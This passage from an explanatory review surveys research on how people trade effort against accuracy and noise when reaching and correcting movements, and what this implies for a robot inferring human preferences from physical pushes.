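They then used the same cost to predict single reaches from one point to another. The predicted speed rose and fell in a smooth bell shape, very close to that of real reaches. With an added cost for time, the model also predicted that longer reaches take more time. But an older theory explains the same bell shape by accuracy. Muscle force contains random error, called signal-dependent noise, that grows with the force, and moving smoothly keeps the resulting error at the target small. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their results which explanation is right, and suggest that both may be.

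The time people take to reach also seems to depend on both energy and accuracy. A fast reach needs large forces, and a slow one gives the body more time to burn energy at its resting rate, so some intermediate duration uses the least energy. *Disentangling the effects of metabolic cost and accuracy on movement speed* (2024) reports that people slowed down when they had extra mass at the hand, much as they would if they minimized energy use. But they moved more slowly than minimizing energy alone would predict. A model that also penalized inaccuracy explained their durations better, as we would expect if slower movements use smaller and therefore less noisy forces.

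People may minimize effort more when a movement requires more of it. In *Load emphasizes muscle effort minimization during selection of arm movement direction*, Wang and Dounskaia (2012) asked 13 people to draw strokes from the centre of a circle to its edge, choosing the directions at random. People favoured the diagonals. Along one diagonal, roughly at right angles to the forearm, the arm's inertia resists motion least. With a 0.454-kilogram load around the wrist, people made a larger share of their strokes in these easier directions (p < 0.01). The effect appeared in both arms, so a difference in skill is unlikely to explain it. However, everyone did the task without the load first, so practice or tiredness could have contributed. Without the load, the researchers detected no influence of muscular effort on the choice of direction.

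### When the cheapest path is curved

There is strong evidence that people save energy when they walk. *Behavioural energetics in human locomotion* (2025) reviews nearly a century of research showing that people tend to choose the speed, step frequency and step width that use the least energy. People have less energy to save when they reach. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, free reaching took about 13% as much energy as normal walking, not counting what the body uses at rest.

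People normally reach along a nearly straight path, which is also close to the path that uses the least energy. In *The central nervous system does not minimize energy cost in arm movements* (2010), Kistemaker, Wong and Gribble separated the two by designing a force field in which the path they calculated to use the least energy was strongly curved. After long exposure to the field, people still moved as they had without it and used substantially more energy than necessary. Having them practise the lowest-energy path did not change the paths they chose freely.

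Kistemaker, Wong and Gribble (2014), in *The cost of moving optimally*, then tested several measures of effort at once. Forty-nine men made 30-centimetre reaches towards and away from the body, each lasting 300 to 500 milliseconds. The field resisted them less if they curved to the right. The average peak force was about 35 newtons in the medium field and 46 in the strong one, and participants reported getting tired. The researchers used a simulated arm with six muscles to calculate how far to the right the path would shift if people minimized each measure.

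| What the simulated arm minimizes | Shift in medium field (mm) | Shift in strong field (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared muscle activation | 35.4 | 47.4 |
| Squared muscle activation, weighted by muscle strength | 95.4 | 122.0 |
| Activation of the hardest-working muscle | 51.7 | 71.7 |
| Squared muscle force | 98.0 | 124.4 |
| Squared muscle force, weighted by muscle strength | 111.4 | 134.1 |
| Rate of change of muscle torque | 7.7 | 22.1 |
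| Jerk | 0 | 0 |
| **Observed shift** | **−0.2** | **−1.5** |

Neither observed shift differs significantly from zero. Each of these groups had only seven men, but they were consistent enough to rule out a rightward shift of more than about 3 millimetres in either field. Every measure of effort in the table predicts a larger shift.

The men did change their paths when doing so made the movement they saw look straighter. Some groups saw a dot that represented the hand but drifted up to 30 millimetres sideways in the middle of the reach, returning to the true position by the end. They could have ignored the drift and still hit the target, but they bent their paths by 4 to 9.5 millimetres in the opposite direction, even when the force field made the new path more effortful. A model that minimized a combination of the jerk they could see and the jerk they could feel predicted all these shifts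 to within about 1.5 millimetres, although the researchers chose the balance between the two to fit the data.

Mistry, Theodorou and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal control of reaching includes kinematic constraints*, found a similar preference when people could not see their hand during the reach. Their force field pushed the hand to the right as it sped up and back to the left as it slowed down. The easiest response was to let the field carry the hand out and back. For six people, the field came on suddenly at full strength, and their paths initially bowed out by 12.8 millimetres on average. After at least 150 successful reaches in the field, the average had fallen to 3.2 millimetres, close to the level before the field was turned on. For ten others, the field came on gradually, and they kept their paths nearly straight throughout.

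A model that minimized only error at the target and effort predicted the opposite, with paths curving more as people learned the field. To reproduce the behaviour, Mistry and colleagues added a penalty on sideways position and velocity that fades during the reach:

cost = error at the target + Σ [effort + e^(−t/τ) (kₚx² + kᵥẋ²)]

Here x is the hand's sideways distance from the straight line, ẋ is its sideways velocity, and kₚ and kᵥ set how much each matters. With τ at 0.07 seconds, the penalty acts mainly at the start. The researchers suggest that the penalty protects people who do not yet understand the forces around them. In simulations, a controller with the penalty performed better when it had the wrong value for the arm's mass. On this account, keeping to a familiar path takes some extra effort but makes a bad miss less likely.

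### Could people still be minimizing effort?

People may need more practice to find the paths that take less effort. Mistry and colleagues expect that longer training could change their result, because people in an earlier study settled on curved, lower-effort paths after extended practice in a different force field. But hours of training made no difference in the 2010 experiment by Kistemaker and colleagues. In the 2014 experiment, people adjusted to the drifting dot early in training and kept the adjustment, so the force field did not prevent them from changing their paths. People in the weightless aircraft revised their timing after only about 30 movements.

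*Energy Constraints Determine the Selection of Reaching Movement Trajectories in Macaque Monkeys* (Jana, Condro and colleagues, 2025) followed practice for much longer, analysing 20 sessions from one monkey and 42 from another, recorded over several months. Each monkey made 19 different short reaches with its arm in a robotic exoskeleton. The kinetic energy of their arms fell with practice, but the monkeys tended towards paths that they could vary slightly without much change in energy, rather than the lowest-energy or straightest paths. The researchers call this a safe range, and it predicted the monkeys' late paths better than minimum energy or straightness did. However, they looked for the safe range only among curvatures that the monkeys commonly produced, which gave it an advantage over the minimum-energy prediction. They also calculated kinetic energy from joint speeds, so some of the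 fall with practice could reflect slower movement rather than a better choice of path.

Another objection is that Kistemaker and colleagues had the wrong model of energy. Huang and colleagues point out that the 2010 experiment did not measure metabolic energy, so nobody knows whether the curved path used less of it. The 2014 experiment partly answers this, because six different measures all favoured a rightward curve. But Wong and colleagues found that a standard muscle model of the same general type overestimated the metabolic energy used in arm swings by up to a factor of six, and underestimated how fast energy use rises with frequency. If rapid changes in force use a lot of energy, the best of the six measures may be the rate of change of muscle torque, which predicted the smallest shifts in the table. Even those shifts were much larger than the observed ones. Measuring people's breath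 on both paths would be the most direct way to settle the matter.

People could also minimize a composite cost in which effort is one term among several. Researchers sometimes estimate such a cost by inverse optimal control, in which they choose a set of possible costs and search for the weights that make the observed movement optimal. This is close to what a robot does in reward inference, and it runs into a similar ambiguity. In the simulations by Kistemaker and colleagues, all the measures in the table predicted nearly the same path when there was no force field. Ordinary reaches therefore provide little evidence about how much each term matters, and a composite that fits them well may still have the wrong weights.

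Wang and Dounskaia tested one composite that earlier researchers had fitted in this way, a weighted sum of mechanical work and joint acceleration. Work was low in some of the directions people preferred, but acceleration was not low in any of them, so the composite explained the preferences less well than work alone. They tested only choices of direction, so the composite might still describe other features of a movement.

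The force-field results also limit how much weight effort can have in the choice of path. Suppose effort costs e(d − D)², where d is how far the path shifts from the usual one and D is the shift that takes least effort. Suppose leaving the usual path costs sd². The total is lowest at

d = D × e / (e + s)

If people minimize squared muscle force, D is 98 millimetres in the medium field. The data limit d to about 3 millimetres, so effort can make up at most about 3% of the combined weight. If people minimize squared muscle activation instead, D is 35 millimetres and the limit is about 8%. The real costs are more complicated than two parabolas, but the calculation shows that effort can have only a small influence on the choice of path, at least in this task.

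The gravity experiment does not contradict this, because the path was fixed and people could only vary the timing. Kistemaker and colleagues suggest that people choose a path without regard to effort and may then choose economical muscle activity to produce it. Bobu and colleagues model a physical correction similarly. In their model, the person first decides how the robot's path should change and then looks for an easy push that will change it that way. The reaching experiments give this two-step idea some support, but they do not show that people handle a robot in the same way.

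Finally, people may save effort only when they understand what they are moving. In *Sensory Agreement Guides Kinetic Energy Optimization of Arm Movements during Object Manipulation* (Farshchiansadegh, Melendez-Calderon and colleagues, 2016), 24 people used a robot handle to move a virtual object. Two of the three groups felt a double pendulum, two heavy rods joined by a hinge, which takes the least energy to move along a curve. One of these groups saw the rods, and the other saw only a dot at the hand. The third group saw the rods but felt a simple mass, which takes the least energy to move in a straight line.

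All three groups began with straight paths. Those who both saw and felt the pendulum soon began to curve towards the path of least effort, though they had not fully matched it after 480 reaches. The other two groups kept moving straight. Seeing the rods was not enough to produce the curves, since the third group saw them too. Feeling the pendulum was not enough either. Farshchiansadegh and colleagues argue that in earlier force-field studies, people saw nothing that could explain the forces and so treated them as a disturbance to resist.

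Someone correcting a robot can see the arm they are pushing, so they may be better able to save effort than people in a force field. But they can't see how stiff the robot's controller is, which also affects how strongly the arm resists.

### What a squared-force penalty captures and misses

The felt effort of a push can reasonably be described as growing with the square of its force. In their second experiment, Morel and colleagues let people choose between two reaches against one resistance and a single reach against a higher one. If felt effort were proportional to force, two reaches against 9 newtons should feel like one against 18. If it grew with the square of force, they should feel like one against 9 × √2, or about 13 newtons. For two of the participants, the matching forces were 12 and 14 newtons. Across all participants, the best estimate of the power was 2, with a 95% credible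 interval of 1.56 to 2.48. This estimate assumes that two identical reaches take exactly twice the effort of one.

Felt effort also grew with the duration of the reach. A reach lasting 1.3 to 2 seconds against 5 newtons felt as hard as one lasting less than 0.8 seconds against 9 newtons. A penalty that sums squared force over time also accounts for this.

People also judged reaches away from the body's midline to be more effortful than reaches towards it, by an amount equivalent to 0.9 to 1.5 newtons of resistance. λ‖uₕ‖² has no term for the person's own arm, so using it can lead a robot to infer a false preference, as unequal effort did in the earlier mug example.

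People also became less sensitive to differences in effort as the effort increased, and their choices depended on its logarithm. The noisily rational model uses the difference between the efforts themselves. With β = 1, it predicts that people will pick the easier option 73% of the time, whether they are choosing between efforts of 1 and 2 or between 11 and 12. If we put logarithms into the same formula, it predicts 67% for the first choice and 52% for the second. When both options are hard, a person may therefore take the slightly harder one without any other reason to prefer it.

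People also differ in how much they mind effort. *Using metabolic energy to quantify the subjective value of physical effort* (2021) found that people on average valued effort at about its metabolic cost, whereas Morel and colleagues found that metabolic cost could not easily explain their participants' choices. The 2021 study also found that as many people overvalued effort as undervalued it. Suppose two people want the mug lowered equally badly, but one minds effort twice as much. Under the squared penalty, that person's best push is half as hard. A robot that uses the same λ for both will infer that this person cares half as much about lowering the mug.

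The penalty also ignores how suddenly a force changes. Suppose someone moves a mass m over a distance D in time T, starting and ending at rest, and minimizes squared force. The best force is

F(t) = (6mD/T²) × (1 − 2t/T)

To move 1 kilogram by 30 centimetres in half a second, someone minimizing squared force would have to push with 7.2 newtons at the first instant and pull back with 7.2 newtons at the last. Muscles can't switch force on and off instantly. For a fixed mass, squared force is proportional to squared acceleration, and *Interpreting the kinematic theory of rapid human movement as an optimal control theory* (2026) notes that minimizing squared acceleration cannot produce plausible acceleration profiles. Minimizing jerk gives more realistic movements. Wong and colleagues' penalty on changing force would also discourage these jumps.

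A squared penalty on force is almost zero when the force is very small, so even the weakest preference justifies a small push. At a given speed, a penalty on absolute work instead grows in proportion to force, starting from the first bit of force. Berret and colleagues proved that someone who minimizes such a penalty during a fast movement will briefly relax both muscles of an opposing pair near peak speed. They also proved that a penalty that is smooth at zero force, such as a squared one, cannot explain these pauses. Recordings of people making fast vertical arm movements showed the pauses.

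We don't know whether the same holds when people push on a robot. If it does, they will leave small errors alone. Under a squared penalty, a robot can take the absence of a push as evidence that the person doesn't want to change its path, but under a penalty like absolute work, it shows only that the change wasn't worth the effort.

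## How people correct a movement already under way

Effort seems to have little influence on the path people choose for a reach, but it could still affect what they do when a reach goes wrong. If a bump or an unsteady muscle takes the hand off course, people can correct the whole error, part of it or none, and they have a fraction of a second to do so. Someone correcting a robot is in a similar position because the robot's movement has already begun.

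### Optimal feedback control

Todorov and Jordan (2002), in *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination*, proposed that the brain corrects movements by whatever rule gives the lowest expected cost, counting both error and effort. In their model, the arm has a state x, which includes the position and velocity of the hand, the force of the muscles and the position of the target. The brain sends a command u, and a moment later the state is

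x(next) = Ax + Bu + noise

A describes how the arm moves on its own, and B describes how it responds to the command. Larger commands bring more noise.

The brain can't observe the state directly, because sensory signals are noisy and arrive late (by 50 milliseconds in several of the simulations). It works instead with an estimate, x̂. It predicts the next state from its own command, compares the sensory signals it expected with those that arrive, and adjusts the estimate to remove part of the difference. Its aim is to minimize the expected value of

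cost = squared error in the task + r × squared command

summed over the movement, where r is the weight on effort. The best command turns out to be proportional to the estimated state, u = −Lx̂. For a reach to a target, Liu and Todorov, in *Evidence for the Flexible Sensorimotor Strategies Predicted by Optimal Feedback Control*, write this rule as

u = kₚ × (target position − hand position) − kᵥ × hand velocity − kₐ × muscle force

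The multipliers kₚ, kᵥ and kₐ are gains. Each sets how strongly the brain responds to one quantity, and all three change during the movement. The rule contains no planned path, so a person who follows it heads for the target from wherever the hand is now. A robot under impedance control instead springs back towards its planned path after every push.

Todorov and Jordan chose the effort weight r rather than measuring it. If r is too large, the best strategy is not to move at all, so they made it small enough that simulated movements did not stop unrealistically short of the target, but large enough to have some effect. They used 0.002 in six simulations and 0.00002 in four others, which modelled a heavier arm. A good fit between such a model and human movement shows that people may penalize large commands, but it is weak evidence about how much they mind effort.

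### Which errors are worth correcting

Suppose someone has to hold their two hands at positions that add up to a target value, and the sum is too large by e. They move the hands by u₁ and u₂, at a cost of

(e + u₁ + u₂)² + r(u₁² + u₂²)

At the lowest cost, a slightly larger movement of either hand would make no difference, so

e + u₁ + u₂ + ru₁ = 0
e + u₁ + u₂ + ru₂ = 0

Subtracting one equation from the other leaves r(u₁ − u₂) = 0. As long as effort has some weight, the hands must therefore move by the same amount, which is

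u₁ = u₂ = −e/(2 + r)

The table uses r = 0.5.

| First hand is off by | Second hand is off by | Error in the sum | Each hand moves by | Error left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correction is the same whichever hand caused the error. If only the hand that caused it moved, the lowest possible cost would be 1.33, compared with 0.8 when both hands move, because splitting a correction between two hands lowers the sum of squares. In the last row, both hands are out of place but the sum is right, so neither moves, because moving them back would take effort without improving the result.

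This is an instance of the minimal intervention principle, the prediction that people correct only those deviations that harm the task. Todorov and Jordan derived it for a wide class of systems in *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*. They call a deviation redundant if it leaves the expected cost of the rest of the movement unchanged. For small deviations, the best rule leaves redundant ones uncorrected and generally responds more strongly to those that raise the cost more. It enlarges deviations that lower the cost.

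A robot that infers what people want can mistake the leftover error for part of their goal. Suppose a person wants the mug 20 centimetres lower. With one arm to move instead of two hands, the formula becomes −e/(1 + r), so at r = 0.25 they push it down by 16 centimetres and leave it 4 centimetres too high. If the robot treats the mug's final position as the goal, it will keep the mug too high from then on. Given r, the robot could multiply the 16 centimetres by 1.25 and recover the full 20.

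The last row of the table covers errors that people ignore. If the robot turns the mug's handle to the left and the person never corrects it, they may like the handle there or may not care. A robot that treats the lack of a correction as approval could infer that the person prefers handles on the left, and later put that preference ahead of something the person does care about.

However, noise in people's movements can also cause an undershoot, even if they aren't saving effort. Suppose there is no effort penalty, but each hand's movement has a random error whose standard deviation is c times the size of the movement. The expected squared error then includes an extra c²(u₁² + u₂²), which has the same form as the effort penalty, and the best correction for each hand is −e/(2 + c²). A person with c² = 0.5 and no effort penalty therefore corrects by the same average amount as a person with r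 = 0.5 and no noise. To show that effort itself matters, an experiment has to separate it from noise.

### Two hands and one cursor

In *Optimal Task-Dependent Changes of Bimanual Feedback Control and Adaptation*, Diedrichsen (2007) tested a task much like the one in the derivation. Ten people reached 10 centimetres forward and up with both hands, each holding a robot handle. In one session, each hand moved its own cursor to its own target. In the other, people moved a single cursor, shown midway between their hands, to a single target. On half the trials, one handle pushed the hand sideways with a force that grew with the hand's speed.

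With two cursors, only the pushed hand corrected. With one cursor, the other hand began to help 190 milliseconds after the start of the movement, and the pushed hand corrected less than it had with two. Diedrichsen hid the cursors during some of the movements to test whether people used both hands only because they saw the shared cursor go astray. The two conditions then differed only in what people believed they were controlling, and people still corrected with both hands when they had one cursor.

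The principle also predicts that in trials without a push, the final positions of the hands should be negatively correlated, because if one hand drifts to the right, the other compensates. The correlation was −0.81 with one cursor and −0.22 with two. When people could not see the cursors, the correlations were −0.44 and −0.18, respectively.

Diedrichsen fitted the weights in the cost function to ordinary movements, then changed only the definition of the error, from each hand's distance to its target to the shared cursor's distance to its target. The model predicted how much each hand would correct, which is a harder test than fitting the model to the corrections afterwards. With no penalty on commands (r = 0) and no noise, any division of the correction between the hands would be equally good. The sharing therefore suggests that people avoid large commands, but it doesn't show whether they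 do so because of effort or noise.

In *Flexible Switching of Feedback Control Mechanisms Allows for Learning*, people corrected their movements differently with one cursor than with two, even though the task could change from one trial to the next. They seem to choose a correction rule for each task without needing a whole session to adapt.

People do not always divide the correction between their hands as the formula predicts, though. In experiments described in *Motor Control*, the single cursor moved at an angle to the direction of the hands, so neither hand had made a mistake, yet the non-dominant hand corrected more than the dominant one. In follow-up experiments, the hand that had recently been making more errors learned more. The article proposes that people assign the error to the hand they trust less. This is hard to reconcile with minimizing effort, under which the cause of an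 error is irrelevant, and also with minimizing noise, under which the less reliable hand should correct less.

### Separating effort from noise

O'Sullivan, Burdet and Diedrichsen (2009), in *Dissociating Variability and Effort as Determinants of Coordination*, used the fact that some fingers are steadier than others. Fifteen people pressed on two force sensors, with one finger of each hand, to hold a total force between 4 and 16 newtons for seven seconds. They earned points only for accuracy.

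The researchers measured how noisy each finger was on its own. Across participants, the right index finger's force varied by an average of 0.82% of its mean, and the left little finger's by 1.61%. Someone who minimized only noise would therefore produce about 79% of the force with the right index finger when using the two together. Someone who minimized the sum of the squared forces would use both equally. Across the finger combinations, people divided the force much more evenly than minimizing noise alone would predict. In the cost function that fitted best, noise had about 13% of the weight and effort had the rest.

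This is more direct evidence for an effort penalty than the experiments on corrections, but "effort" here means squared force. O'Sullivan and colleagues point out that the energy a muscle uses to hold still is more closely related to force than to squared force. If so, every way of dividing the same total force between the hands would use about the same energy. People might also press equally with both hands out of habit.

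The fitted model predicts an undershoot of only 0.065% of the target force, and the observed average did not differ significantly from that. So people who have several seconds and can see their error may save effort without falling noticeably short. They would undershoot as much as in the worked examples only if they put much more weight on effort or had some other reason to stop early.

### Corrections that come late

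Liu and Todorov found that people undershot a target that moved during their reach, and that lack of time could not fully explain it. Seven people moved a pointer 30 centimetres across a table to a target. On three-quarters of the trials, the target jumped 5 centimetres at right angles to the movement, 100, 200 or 300 milliseconds after the movement began. The movement had to take between 600 and 800 milliseconds, and people could not see their hand until it stopped. They fell short of the new target by significantly more after the latest jumps than after the earlier ones. But their corrections after the latest jumps lasted about 400 milliseconds, while an accurate 5-centimetre movement on its own takes just under 300.

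The feedback rule suggests why. In the model, the gain on position, kₚ, peaks early and then falls, while the gains on velocity and muscle force are large near the end. A strong response to position at that stage would make the arm oscillate around the target like a stiff spring when the person is trying to stop. A large late command also takes effort and adds noise that the person has no time to correct. The best compromise is to stop without oscillating, a little short of the target.

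If that is right, people should come closer to the target when they don't have to stop gently. In a second experiment, eight people reached around an obstacle to touch a board held by a robot, which could jerk it 9 centimetres sideways early or late in the reach. They had to touch the board softly in one session and could hit it hard in the other. After late jumps, they undershot less when they could hit it hard, even though those movements took less time. Ten more people showed the same difference in a third experiment, in which the board sank steadily so that they could see how much time they had left.

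When people had to stop gently after a late jump, they ran out of time on 40% of trials in the second experiment and 31% in the third, compared with 12% and 7% when they could hit the board. Liu and Todorov take this as a sign that people trade time against accuracy even when told that the time limit is fixed. They had to exclude failed trials from the analysis (21% of all trials in the second experiment and 42% in the third), so the measured undershoots come only from successful movements.

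These experiments varied how much stopping mattered but did not vary effort. Liu and Todorov acknowledge that their evidence for an energy cost is indirect, since the model just fitted better when it included one. In the model, either a greater weight on energy or more noise increases the undershoot.

If the same thing happens when people push on robots, the meaning of a push depends on its timing. Someone who notices that the mug is too high just before it reaches the table may give it only a small push, to avoid upsetting the landing. The basic update rule of Losey and colleagues would then record a weaker preference than if the same person had noticed earlier.

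### What people leave uncorrected

The minimal intervention principle also predicts where movements will vary. Todorov and Jordan had people move through either 5 or 21 targets. With 5, the hand's position varied more between the targets and less at them than with 21. Models they built to track the average path in each condition did not reproduce this change. In a second data set, eight people either moved through six targets or traced smooth curves. The difference between the highest and lowest variance along the path, divided by the average variance, was 2.10 with targets and 1.43 with curves. This comparison is less direct because the paths in the two conditions did not match.

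Liu and Todorov saw a similar pattern in their third experiment, where people had to hit a vertical stripe. Errors in height, which did not matter, varied more than sideways errors. People also made little use of vision to follow the board as it sank, but readily followed it when it jumped sideways.

Nashed, Crevecoeur and Scott (2012), in *Influence of the behavioral goal and environmental obstacles on rapid feedback responses*, studied reaches to a circle, to a horizontal bar, and to a circle with a narrow obstacle in the way. The theory predicts that a person knocked sideways will return to the circle if that is the target, but will carry on to a different point along the bar if the bar is the target. *An approximate stochastic optimal control framework to simulate nonlinear neuro-musculoskeletal models* applied the theory to a simulated arm with realistic muscles. The simulation reproduced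 people's paths, their variability and how their corrections changed across the three tasks.

The demands of a task can change during a movement. In *Continuous Tracking of Task Parameters Tunes Reaching Control Online*, De Comite, Crevecoeur and Lefèvre (2022) changed the width of a target while people were reaching for it and pushed on their arms. Earlier work had shown that people adjust their feedback gains when a target abruptly changes shape, but they might have been switching between two rules prepared in advance. To test this, De Comite and colleagues varied how fast the width changed. In *Continuous evaluation of cost-to-go for flexible reaching control and online decisions*, a model that updates the expected remaining cost during the reach reproduced the behaviour for slow, fast and instantaneous changes. After a push, the hand ended farther from the centre when the target was less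 demanding. A robot should therefore be careful about how long it relies on the fact that a person didn't correct it earlier. Someone who didn't mind where the robot's arm went may start to mind when a colleague puts a laptop on the table.

People do not completely ignore irrelevant things when they correct a movement. In *Parallel Specification of Visuomotor Feedback Gains during Bimanual Reaching to Independent Goals*, participants reached with both hands to separate targets while the experimenters shifted the cursors. As expected, they corrected more strongly towards narrow targets than wide ones. But they also corrected more strongly with one hand when the other hand's target was narrow (p = 0.007), which did not help with the task. When one goal affects the correction towards another like this, a robot could mistake the effect for a preference about the second goal.

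In all of these experiments, the researchers varied the task but not the effort it took, so the results show that people respond to what the task requires. Someone with noisy muscles who was trying to be accurate would behave in much the same way as someone trying to save effort. The results are still useful for reward inference, because the errors people choose to correct carry information about what they want.

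The strength of a correction may also carry information. *Sensorimotor feedback loops are selectively sensitive to reward* found that when people could earn a reward, three of the five arm muscles recorded responded more strongly to a jump of the target, but no sooner. This fits the assumption that people push harder when more is at stake, although a jump of the cursor did not produce the same increase.

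### Stronger corrections when disturbances are unpredictable

People sometimes correct more vigorously than someone trying to save effort would. In the two-hand example, suppose a further random disturbance, averaging zero, may hit the sum. It adds the same amount to the expected cost whatever the person does, so the best correction is still −e/(2 + r). But Crevecoeur, Scott and Cluff (2019), in *Robust Control in Human Reaching Movements*, found that when force fields came on unexpectedly, people moved faster and responded more strongly to pushes, both of which take larger forces.

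Crevecoeur and colleagues explain this by robust control, in which a person guards against disturbances they cannot model. *Mini-max feedback control as a computational theory of sensorimotor control* (Ueyama, 2014) describes one version, in which the brain minimizes the worst-case cost instead of the average cost. Any remaining error is then more dangerous, because the next disturbance could make it bigger. If this doubles the weight on squared error in the two-hand example, each hand moves by −0.89 instead of −0.8, and the remaining error falls from 0.4 to 0.22.

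Maurus, Jackson and colleagues (2023), in *The nervous system tunes sensorimotor gains when reaching in variable mechanical environments*, found that people responded more strongly to what they saw and felt when the disturbances were more variable. Mistry and colleagues found that people moving in force fields preferred straight paths even though these took some extra effort, which may be another form of the same caution.

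People steering a vehicle face a similar choice between controlling it firmly and saving effort. In *Human Steering Control Under Unpredictable Disturbances*, Liu, Cooke and colleagues had 22 people steer a moving platform along narrow, medium and wide roads while random forces disturbed it. The minimal intervention principle predicts weaker corrections on the wide road, where drifting does less harm.

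Vigorous responses can still reflect an optimal trade-off between error and effort, because over a whole movement, unlike in the one-step example, a person can prepare for expected disturbances. Liu and Todorov computed the best feedback rule for a world in which targets often jump. It corrected jumps better than a rule designed for stationary targets, but made movements more variable when nothing jumped. People showed the same increase in variability. *A Very Fast Time Scale of Human Motor Adaptation* reports that corrections to an unpredictable force field become tuned to that field within a single movement, so some of the change may be very fast learning. Under these explanations, people still trade off error against effort, but a push of a given size does not always reflect the same balance between the two.

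That matters most when the robot is new to the person. Someone who doesn't know how the arm will react may correct it firmly to be safe. A robot that always assumed r = 0.5 would infer from the stronger correction in the worst-case example that the person cared twice as much about the error. As the person got used to the robot, their pushes might become gentler, and the robot would infer that they cared less, even though they still wanted the mug at the same height.

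## Variability in human pushes

Even someone who has worked with a robot for weeks won't push it the same way twice to correct the same mistake. The noisily rational model describes all this variation with one number, the rationality coefficient β, but pushes vary for at least four reasons. Muscles produce random error that grows with force, the signal-dependent noise described in earlier sections. People let details vary that don't affect the task, such as which part of the table the mug passes over. They also try different pushes to see how the robot reacts. And some people always push harder or less steadily than others.

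A robot should treat each source of variability in human pushes differently. It can average out noise over many pushes, but averaging won't correct for a person who always pushes hard. Variation that people don't correct is useful because it shows what they don't care about.

### Noise that grows with force

Suppose a push u earns a reward of θ·u and costs λ‖u‖² in effort. The noisily rational model gives

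P(u) ∝ exp(β(θ·u − λ‖u‖²)) ∝ exp(−βλ‖u − θ/(2λ)‖²)

The second form is a bell curve centred on the best push, θ/(2λ), with a variance of 1/(2βλ) along each axis. Changing θ moves the curve but doesn't change its width. So according to the model, people miss their intended push by the same number of newtons on average, whether they want a slight change or a drastic one.

Suppose instead that the standard deviation is 10% of the force (an illustrative figure), so it is 0.2 newtons for a 2-newton push and 2 newtons for a 20-newton push. If a designer sets βλ to 0.5, the model's standard deviation is 1 newton for every push, which is correct only for a 10-newton push. A robot that combines several pushes should weight each by the inverse of its variance, so this β gives the wrong weight to pushes of any other size.

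| Intended push (N) | Actual standard deviation (N) | Standard deviation in the model (N) | Weight the robot gives, relative to the right weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1/25 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The robot relies too much on hard pushes and too little on gentle ones. If it measures 17 newtons and the person could have intended 17 or 20, it calculates odds of 90 to 1 in favour of 17, when they should be less than 4 to 1. If it measures 1.5 newtons and the options are 1.5 and 2, it calculates nearly even odds, when they should be 30 to 1 in favour of 1.5. Overconfidence about hard pushes does more harm under the basic update rule, because those pushes also change the weights most.

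When people try to hold a force steady, it varies by less than 10%. In *Performing Isometric Force Control in Combination with a Cognitive Task*, the standard deviation was about 3.3% of the mean force when people held 10% of their maximum, and about 2.4% when they held 50%. The force from single fingers varied even less in tests by O'Sullivan and colleagues. Muscles' electrical activity varies more, by 13% of its mean on average in *Normalized Index of Synergy for Evaluating the Coordination of Motor Commands* and by about 20% in *Neural Control Adaptation to Motor Noise Manipulation*. None of these experiments measured brief pushes on a moving robot, which probably vary more than a force held against a fixed sensor.

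The noise may not grow quite in proportion to force. If the standard deviation grows as force to the power p, then p is 1 for proportional growth and 0 under the noisily rational model. In the experiment with 10% and 50% of maximum force, the standard deviation rose about 3.5 times for a fivefold increase in force, so p was about 0.78. For muscle activity, *Neural Control Adaptation to Motor Noise Manipulation* found 0.81 to 0.82. An older experiment by Jones and colleagues found 1.05 for force. *Effects of task and age on the magnitude and structure of force* found that force varied most, relative to its size, at the weakest level tested. Gentle pushes may therefore be less precise, relative to their size, than stronger ones, but all these values of p are much closer to 1 than to 0.

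Researchers dispute the cause of the noise. Nagamori, Laine and colleagues (2021), in *Force variability is mostly not motor noise*, simulated a shin muscle with 200 motor units, each a nerve cell and the muscle fibres it drives. As a nerve cell fires faster, the twitches of its fibres merge into a smooth pull, so noise from the simulated muscle did not grow steadily with force and was well below the variability measured in people. They attribute most of that variability to the way the nervous system controls force, including its use of feedback.

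Force still varies more when people push harder. But if Nagamori and colleagues are right, how much it varies depends on circumstances, so a designer can't measure the variability once and treat it as a fixed property of muscle. The cognitive task experiment supports this, because doing a mental task at the same time made people less steady at the higher force. A measurement made in a quiet laboratory may underestimate the variability of someone who corrects a robot while cooking.

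### What people hold steady

Suppose someone lowers the mug five times. It ends up 19, 20, 20, 20 and 21 centimetres above the table, and 33, 40, 40, 40 and 47 centimetres from the person's body. They probably care more about its height than about its distance. A robot that uses the linear reward θ·u can't infer this, because in that model the variance doesn't depend on θ. It needs a reward with a preferred value x*, such as −w(x − x*)². If we ignore the effort of pushing, the noisily rational model gives x a variance of 1/(2βw), so a smaller variance implies a larger weight w. The variances here are 0.5 and 24.5, which would make the weight on height 49 times the weight on distance.

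Motor researchers make a similar inference with uncontrolled manifold analysis. The uncontrolled manifold is the set of all combinations of movements or forces that give the same result. If someone has to press with a total of 10 newtons using two fingers, the manifold includes 5 + 5, 4 + 6 and 7 + 3. Researchers divide the variation across repetitions into a part that keeps the total the same and a part that changes it. If the first part is larger per dimension, they conclude that the person is controlling the total.

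Sternad, Park and colleagues (2010), in *Coordinate Dependence of Variability Analysis*, describe an early study that used this method to test whether people aiming a pistol were stabilizing the direction of the barrel or the arm's centre of mass. Their joint angles varied relatively more in ways that preserved the direction of the barrel, which made it the more likely goal. A robot could compare candidate features in the same way.

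This kind of variation is also some evidence against strict effort minimization. The minimal intervention principle explains why people don't correct a harmless deviation, but someone who always chose the easiest combination would produce few such deviations. *Understanding and Synergy* points out that if there is a single best combination, large variation along the manifold means large departures from it. These departures may require very little extra effort, though. Pressing with 6 + 4 newtons instead of 5 + 5 raises the sum of squared forces only from 50 to 52.

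### When steadiness misleads

The result of an uncontrolled manifold analysis can depend on how researchers describe the movement. Sternad and colleagues simulated 500 attempts to point at a target line with a two-jointed arm, scattering the hand equally in all directions. They measured the angle of the forearm either from the upper arm or from a fixed line through the shoulders, which are equally valid ways to describe the same posture. The variation that kept the hand on the target line was 227% of the variation that moved it off when they measured from the upper arm, which suggests skilled control, but 102% when they measured from the shoulder line, which suggests none.

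A robot has the same problem when it compares features with different units. Height and distance are both in centimetres, but to compare the steadiness of height with that of tilt, the robot needs a rule for how many degrees count as much as a centimetre. Scaling every feature to lie between 0 and 1 provides such a rule, but the person may weigh the features differently.

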